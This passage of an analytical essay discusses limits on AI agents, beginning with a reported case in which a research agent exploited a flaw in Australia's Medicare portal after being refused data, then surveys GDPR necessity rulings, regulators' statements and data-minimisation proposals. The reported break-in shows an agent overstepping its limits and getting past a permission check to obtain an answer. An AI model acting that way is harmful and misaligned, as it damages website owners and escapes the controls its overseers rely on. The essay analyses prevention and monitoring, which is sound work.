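OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by withholding live internet access, as it now does in these environments. An agent that can read only stored pages cannot send a harmful request to a government server, and the same would be true of an AGI that could not break out of its environment. But an agent limited to stored pages cannot answer some questions. Many statistics sites produce a table only after a visitor chooses a region and a year, so a stored copy may not contain the table the agent needs.

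A list of forbidden websites would have been weaker. The agents retrieved the health institute's statistics through outside browsing and download services. If OpenAI had blocked the institute's address but allowed those services, the agents might still have reached the data.

The Medicare portal already had a permission check outside the model, but the agent got past it by finding a weakness in the portal. Unlike the agents that Cheong and colleagues tested, the agent had no access to the refused data until then. A check that an AI has no permission to change protects very little if the AI can find a flaw in it, and a more capable system would presumably find flaws in better-protected websites.

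Services Australia did set one effective limit by keeping individual claims and personal information in systems separate from the portal. Albanese said there was no evidence that the breach had spread further. If the agency had run the portal on its patient database, the same weakness might have exposed medical histories.

Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. They have good reason to, because criminals can use agents too. But an AI company can't rely on every website being secure, and it has a much better chance of securing the environment where its own agent runs.

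### What depends on the agent accepting a refusal

Stored pages are enough for some research, but an agent has to send requests to a live website to book a dentist's appointment. An outside check can restrict which sites the agent contacts and what kinds of request it makes, but a request that looks normal may still exploit an unknown weakness. The website's owner then depends on the agent to stop when the site refuses a request.

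Training that rewards a correct figure but not an honest "not available" favours agents that get around refusals. To make this less likely, developers could include questions to which "not available" is the right answer, and penalise any answer obtained by bypassing a control. They would have to inspect how the agent got its answer, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether it bypassed a control.

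Accepting every refusal would not have been enough in the other Australian cases, because the Victorian access key was exposed and the New South Wales system returned its settings and logs when the agent made requests through a public tool. An agent would also have to judge what an organisation meant to make public, and people can disagree about that, as OpenAI's uncertainty about the Victorian data shows.

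OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in 100 million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would produce ten break-ins, so even very reliable training may leave too many failures.

OpenAI also needs to notice the failures. It had records of the June run but took up to 54 days to identify the incident in them, and Services Australia did not detect it. If OpenAI is right about its current monitoring, an alert might have come too late to keep the agent out of the portal, but staff could have stopped the run and warned Services Australia in June.

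## European data protection law and AI agents

Australia's government responded to the Medicare break-in by planning new laws, while Holmberg relies on an existing one, the GDPR. It has applied across the European Union since 2018, and the UK kept a very similar version after leaving the EU. The GDPR mainly aims to protect people from misuse of their data. It limits the harm a misaligned system could do only where that harm depends on personal data.

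### Purpose, necessity and design

Most duties in the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Someone who lets an agent read their own mail is probably exempt, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities, but this exemption does not extend to the company that provides the agent.

Suppose a company offers an agent that books dental check-ups. Article 5 of the GDPR requires the company to collect personal data for a specified purpose and not to reuse them for an incompatible one. It could not sell the appointment dates to an insurer just because it already had them. Article 5 also requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The agent may check when the user is free, but it doesn't need the names of the user's other appointments. The requirement that data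 be adequate can also call for more data, since a dentist who isn't told about a penicillin allergy has too little.

The company also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. One is consent. The other five, which include performing a contract with the person and pursuing a legitimate interest, cover only processing that is necessary for that purpose. Their scope therefore depends on how courts interpret "necessary".

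Article 25 applies these principles to product design. By default, a product may process only the data that each specific purpose requires, so the booking agent should start with the narrow calendar permission without the user having to find a setting. This is close to fail-safe defaults, Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system should start with no access. Article 25 also requires companies to build in safeguards, but it takes the cost of those safeguards into account, so a company can argue that a better safeguard is too expensive.

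The GDPR also makes an exception for scientific research, which it does not treat as incompatible with the original purpose for collecting the data, as long as the researchers apply safeguards such as minimisation. This exception matters for Holmberg's broad purpose of advancing human knowledge, and an AGI company might therefore try to describe much of its work as research.

### What Article 22 restricts

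Article 22 is the GDPR's best-known restriction on weaker AI, but it is too narrow to support Holmberg's view that such legal restrictions are a sign that people don't want AI heavily involved in their lives. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision only if a machine makes it alone and it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

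Article 22 of the GDPR does not limit how much an AI may read. It would not apply if an AI system studied everything about a loan applicant but left the decision to a bank employee who really considered the case. It also does not stop an AI from sorting someone's letters or suggesting what to say to their sister.

Article 22 has three exceptions that let a machine make even significant decisions alone. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

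A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who only approves the machine's output. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes a similar view of agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) explains that the ICO wants organisations to assess the whole chain of an agent's decisions. A human check at one point in the chain may not be enough, and the reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome.

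Australia and California are adopting similar rules, which Min cites in *The ADM moment* to argue that privacy law will do more than AI law to govern agents. From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations must disclose how computer programs use personal information in significant decisions. From 1 January 2027, California will enforce rules that require notice, an explanation, and a chance to opt out or appeal to a human. Like Article 22, these rules concern decisions about people, so they do little to limit an agent that reads widely but makes no important decisions.

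### How courts decide what is necessary

The Court of Justice interprets necessity more strictly than many companies do. *Mousse* (C-394/23), decided in January 2025, concerned a French railway company's website that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" before buying a ticket. Mousse, an anti-discrimination association, had complained to the French regulator, which found nothing wrong.

The company said it needed customers' titles to address them politely. The Court replied that a contract justifies using data only if the data are objectively indispensable to something integral to that contract, in this case a train journey, and that the company could greet people politely without mentioning gender. The company also pointed to night trains with carriages reserved for one gender. The Court accepted that this might justify asking passengers on those trains for their titles, but not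 everyone who buys a daytime ticket.

The company could not easily rely on its legitimate interests either. It would have had to tell customers what those interests were when it collected the data, and use no more data than was strictly necessary. Even then, the risk of discrimination could outweigh the company's interest. A customer's right to object afterwards did not make the collection any more necessary.

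*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, was about Facebook linking its users' accounts to their activity on Instagram, WhatsApp and many outside websites. Germany's competition authority had ordered the company in 2019 to stop doing so without proper consent. Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that it needed the data to provide the personalised service it had promised.

The Court accepted that personalised content might be useful to users but doubted that it was necessary, because Meta could offer an equivalent social network without it. Personalised advertising did not justify the practice without users' consent, even though the service was free. Users had to be able to refuse the extra processing and still use Facebook, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

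*Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided in October 2024, shows that data minimisation can limit a company even when it has a legal basis for processing data. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, received advertisements aimed at gay people although he had not put his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile and had mentioned it once at a public panel discussion. The Court held that a social network may not use all the personal data it has gathered, on and off its platform, for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. His public remark did not entitle Meta to collect other evidence of his orientation from outside websites and apps.

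The value of information showed that the lender in the earlier example earned about 3% more with health records, but not whether that gain justified using them. Under these rulings, the lender would have great difficulty showing that the records were indispensable, because it could still make loans without them. The Court also thought that a social network without personalisation could be an equivalent alternative, even though it is worse for some people. It set no numerical limit on how much worse a less intrusive version may be, so judges also have to decide that.

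None of the three cases involved an AI agent, but their reasoning carries over fairly well. If an agent searched a mailbox for the date of somebody's last check-up, a court could question why it didn't ask the user instead. In the *Bundeskartellamt* case, the Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item makes the stricter rules apply to the whole set. Almost every mailbox contains something about somebody's health, so those rules could apply to all of it. The user can consent to the use of their own medical details, but probably not to the use of medical details in a friend's letter.

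### The proposal to amend the GDPR

These rules may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Its original text would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, subject to safeguards and to the rights of the people concerned. It would also rewrite Article 22 so that companies could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

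Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has agreed its position on simplifying data protection rules. This does not change the law. The Council and the European Parliament must still adopt the same text, which may not keep the Commission's wording.

If it does survive, companies will find it easier to justify training an AI on personal data. They would still have to define a purpose and use only the data necessary for it, because the Commission did not propose to remove those principles.

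### People who write to someone with an agent

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's data protection regulator described a case in which several companies had planned to go much further. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads their supervision across the EU.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) concerns agents that users connect to their e-mail and direct messages. Several companies had intended to train their AI models on data from those messages. After discussions with the regulator, they committed not to train on private communications. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion that breaks the GDPR, and has threatened further action where necessary.

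Much of the statement is about people who never chose to use an agent. Suppose a man emails a friend about his debts, and the friend has connected an agent to her inbox. He hasn't agreed to this and probably doesn't know that an agent can read his email. Nobody has shown him a privacy notice or a setting to switch off. The Data Protection Commission reminds people that they can opt out of AI training, but that is little help to someone who has no account with the company and doesn't know it has his email.

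The commitments prevent a model from memorising what he wrote and repeating it later to strangers, but the statement deals only with training, so they don't stop the agent from reading his letter at run time. The regulator says it will keep assessing other problems with agents. It also got several companies to commit not to train on sensitive data such as health records, but talks on that subject were still under way.

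The statement doesn't name the companies or set out their commitments in full, so outsiders can't tell exactly what each one promised. It also doesn't specify how the companies would treat a private message that a user pastes into a chatbot.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) often works through talks with companies that come to it voluntarily before they launch a product, and it recommends changes. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 and has a chapter on data minimisation. According to Legal 500's *DPC AI Insights Report* (2026), the DPC says these talks secured significant improvements in areas including data minimisation.

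The talks covered about 180 AI products and services. Companies delayed or cancelled nine launches as a result, while the regulator says 95% of its AI engagements led to a launch without delay. Of the products launched in 2024 and 2025, 59% received recommendations. These figures don't show whether the companies made large changes before launch or the regulator asked for small ones.

The recommendations are not binding, but if a company ignores them, the regulator can open a formal inquiry or, in urgent cases, ask the High Court to suspend the processing. Legal 500 notes that two leading technology companies were already under formal inquiry over personal data connected with their AI models. Woollacott (2026) writes in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the regulator expects more cases involving agents.

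### Regulators in Britain, Hong Kong and elsewhere

On 8 October 2026, the ICO asked organisations for evidence on how they manage the data protection risks of agents. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that ten of the AI developers the ICO had already spoken to had changed their data practices. An ICO director warned that an agent's autonomy was no excuse for poor compliance.

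The call for evidence covered security, transparency, responsibility, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and legal bases. It also set out what the ICO expects in the meantime. Legal 500 describes several of these expectations, some of which come close to Holmberg's proposal:

- An organisation should choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and match its permissions to the risk. The ICO mentions least privilege as one emerging approach.
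- It could register each agent to a named owner, with a set purpose and a set of permissions.
- An agent that spots a new use for personal data may not assume that the new use is compatible with the original purpose.
- A user's instruction does not provide a legal basis for everything the agent goes on to do.

The last point matters most to the man with the debts. His friend may ask her agent to summarise her inbox, but her request doesn't settle whether the company may process his letter.

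The ICO also warned that calling product development "research" would not necessarily qualify it for the research exception. But Legal 500 points out that the ICO had accepted in its February guidance that training an algorithm to make better decisions could count as scientific research. The ICO was planning to update that guidance, so the limits of the exception are unsettled in Britain.

In the blog post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026), one of the ICO's directors, promises guidance in spring 2027. Malcolm asks developers to build in privacy from the start, and advises users to begin with limited access and not to connect every account an agent suggests. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

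In November 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that carries out everyday tasks, in the UK before the guidance was ready. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says that before the launch the regulator explained Meta's duties to the company, and that Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) adds that Meta changed its consumer terms after talks with the competition regulator. It also notes that an update can give an agent a new source of data without changing the product's overall purpose. A company that checked the agent before launch may then need to check it again.

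Hong Kong's privacy commissioner issued guidance earlier, on 25 August. According to PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026), the first of nine recommendations is that organisations minimise data and ringfence the information and systems an agent may access for a specific purpose.

The same announcement describes three domestic workers in Hong Kong who gave lenders their employers' names, home addresses and phone numbers when applying for loans. They had a good reason to know the addresses, since they worked there, but they used them for an unrelated purpose without asking their employers. The commissioner sent all three a warning letter. An AI agent could misuse an address in the same way, but the warning would have to go to the company or person responsible for the agent.

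Regulators have also begun to coordinate. Privacy authorities from the G7 countries discussed agents in June but issued no joint statement on them, according to Mondaq's *G7 Data Protection And Privacy Authorities Discuss Key Data Protection Issues*. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection regulators, adopted a resolution on agents at its Brussels meeting from 16 to 18 November. LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana* reports that Canada's commissioner sponsored the resolution, which calls for human oversight and for applying existing data protection duties to agents. The resolution gives regulators a common position but sets no new legal deadlines.

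### A strict rule tied to the user's task

Brett Frischmann, a law professor, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, want a firmer rule. They write in *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents* (2026) that companies should collect and use only data "strictly necessary for a user-specified and authorized task". The law would allow exceptions only if a company could show that the person understood what they were agreeing to.

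Under the GDPR, by contrast, the controller states the purpose, so a company that says it wants to improve its services can call almost any data relevant. If necessity depends instead on the user's request, such as booking a dental check-up, the company cannot enlarge the task by rewriting its privacy policy. This fixes much of the weakness in Holmberg's broad wording.

Frischmann and Schneier argue that AI agents are more intimate than a browser or a phone, because they work unsupervised and see data from many parts of a person's life. They expect companies to use this data for advertising, personalised prices and manipulation unless the law stops them. They add that law firms, hospitals and banks already insist on narrow tasks and limited data when they buy agents, while companies ask consumers to hand over everything.

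They also think the rule would limit harm, because an agent allowed to perform only authorised tasks cannot go looking for other things to do, and criminals cannot steal data that a company has deleted. The point about deletion is sound, but the point about authorised tasks depends on enforcement outside the model, since a rule addressed to a company does not by itself restrain its agent.

A user can also set a task so broad, such as managing their whole life, that the rule excludes little more than Holmberg's does. The rule gives the friend's correspondent little protection, because she sets the task and he has no say in it. A strict rule would need a separate limit for other people's data, and the ICO's position on user instructions could be a starting point.

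Frischmann and several computer scientists have tried to show how users could control an agent in practice. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) divides the choices users should have into five categories. The examples here are for the dental agent.

| Category | What the user could decide |
|---|---|
| Presence | Whether a software update may add the agent or let it run in the background |
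| Collection | Whether it may record words the user deletes before sending a request |
| Further use and sharing | Whether the company may train on the conversation or let its staff read it |
| Persistence | Whether the agent may stay connected to the calendar after booking |
| Autonomy | Whether it may accept a different time without asking |

In October 2026, Kochar's team checked the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies for controls of this kind. Only 14 of the 29 products to which the question applied let users opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising. Seven of 29 let them refuse analytics or product improvement, and six of 30 let them refuse review by human staff. Companies stated whether a setting was on or off by default for only 40% of the settings. The team did not test whether the controls worked, and may have missed some that companies offer only outside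 the United States.

Kochar and colleagues also built eight small demonstrations. In one, a patient asks about a blood pressure reading, and the system would normally send the conversation to an analytics log, a training dataset and a pharmaceutical advertiser. With all three uses turned off, the patient gets the same answer. In another, an update gives an assistant two new tools, one of which tracks behaviour, and a consent check keeps both off until the user approves them.

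Other demonstrations show the limits of this approach. When an agent researched a phone across eight publishers, the publishers that respected the user's preference stopped logging the visits, but the AI provider's log was essentially unchanged. A search system still inferred facts about the user's health and money from ordinary searches, but did not store them. Not storing these guesses keeps a profile from building up, but it would not stop a system from using them immediately.

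### The case for wide access

Developers argue that an agent is more useful if it knows more about its user. In a July 2025 open letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that the most useful AI would know people deeply and understand their goals. He expected people to wear glasses that let it see and hear what they do. Two months earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had described his ideal as a model that holds the context of a person's whole life, including every conversation they have had and every e-mail they have read.

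In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that agents need personal information to act effectively for their users, but add that this raises privacy concerns. An agent that knows its user is vegetarian and short of money will suggest better restaurants. An agent with wide access can also notice things nobody thought to ask about, such as a flight that clashes with a child's operation. Under a strict necessity rule, an agent asked only to book the flight might never see the clash.

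The argument is strongest when the user bears the downsides and gets the benefits. The theory of the value of information implies that free data can only help an ideal agent that shares its user's goals. But Zuckerberg's glasses would also record everyone the user meets, and Altman's model would hold letters that people wrote for one reader, though all these people get little of the benefit.

An agent can also have wide access to personal data without the company using that data for other purposes. The agent may need to read a calendar to find a scheduling clash, but the company doesn't need to train on that calendar or use it to advertise to its owner. Kochar and colleagues report that in four of their demonstrations, users got the same result after refusing such uses. They conclude that privacy controls often don't make a service much less useful.

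That conclusion is too generous when applied to memory. In another demonstration, a user mentions being vegetarian and on a tight budget, then asks for restaurants in a later session. With the privacy controls on, the assistant recalls nothing from the first session, so the user has to repeat both details. This is a small inconvenience, but it would recur with every preference and every task, and people who tire of repeating themselves may grant permanent access. Setting many separate controls could also tire people, and Kochar's team recommends user studies on how to reduce that burden.

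Developers have argued for wide access, but OpenAI (2026) also published a report on a privacy hackathon with chapters on data minimisation and on users' privacy preferences for agents. A company can support both wide access and data minimisation if it lets users choose to give the agent wide access and limits its own further use of the data by default. Frischmann and Schneier doubt that companies with advertising revenue will do this voluntarily.

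### How far the law can enforce a limit

A regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is higher, for breaking the GDPR's basic principles. The threat of a fine can lead the company to build better access permissions, but a misaligned AGI would have no reason of its own to care about the fine unless losing money interfered with its goals.

It may not be clear which company to fine, because one may supply the model, another the agent and a third the tools. Legal 500 reports that some developers told the ICO they were controllers only for development, maintenance and security, and that others were responsible for what happened afterwards. The ICO replied that a company which sets an agent's permissions or access controls may be a controller too. That gives companies a reason to take permissions seriously, though it might also tempt some to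 leave the settings to their customers.

Broad purposes are another obstacle. The *Schrems* ruling limits them somewhat, since even a clearly stated purpose such as advertising did not allow Meta to use all the data it had gathered for as long as it liked. But a regulator or a court has to apply that reasoning to each product. A deeper difficulty, as Minssen points out in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, is that data protection law assumes somebody can state the purpose, while agents pursue open-ended objectives and create their own workflows.

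Courts are also slow. More than four years passed between the German order against Facebook and the Court of Justice's ruling on it, and in that time an AI company might release several generations of models. If a company has already trained a model on private letters, deleting the letters does not remove what the model learned from them.

The Irish commitments avoided that problem because the regulator acted before the planned training. The companies had a reason to cooperate, since they wanted to offer their agents in Europe and the regulator could have gone to court. The same approach could work for an AGI if its developer consults a regulator before training and wants to sell the system openly. It would not work for a developer that trained an AGI in secret or planned to use it only internally.

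Somebody also has to check that companies keep their promises. Kochar and colleagues point out that users can inspect an agent on their own computer to see whether it kept the data from a session, but must take the company's word for an agent that runs in the cloud. Earlier privacy signals for web browsers suggest that such promises may be unreliable. Websites widely ignored Do Not Track, which depended on self-regulation. Compliance with its successor, Global Privacy Control, has slowly improved since several American states began to enforce it.

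Data protection law protects people less when an agent causes harm without using personal data. If the Medicare portal held only aggregate statistics, as the Australian government said, a breach would fall largely outside the GDPR even if it had happened in Europe. The ICO has nonetheless questioned some leading AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute after allegations that agents had bypassed protections and accessed outside systems. It can investigate what those agents did with personal data, but other laws and regulators would deal with an agent that shut down a power station.
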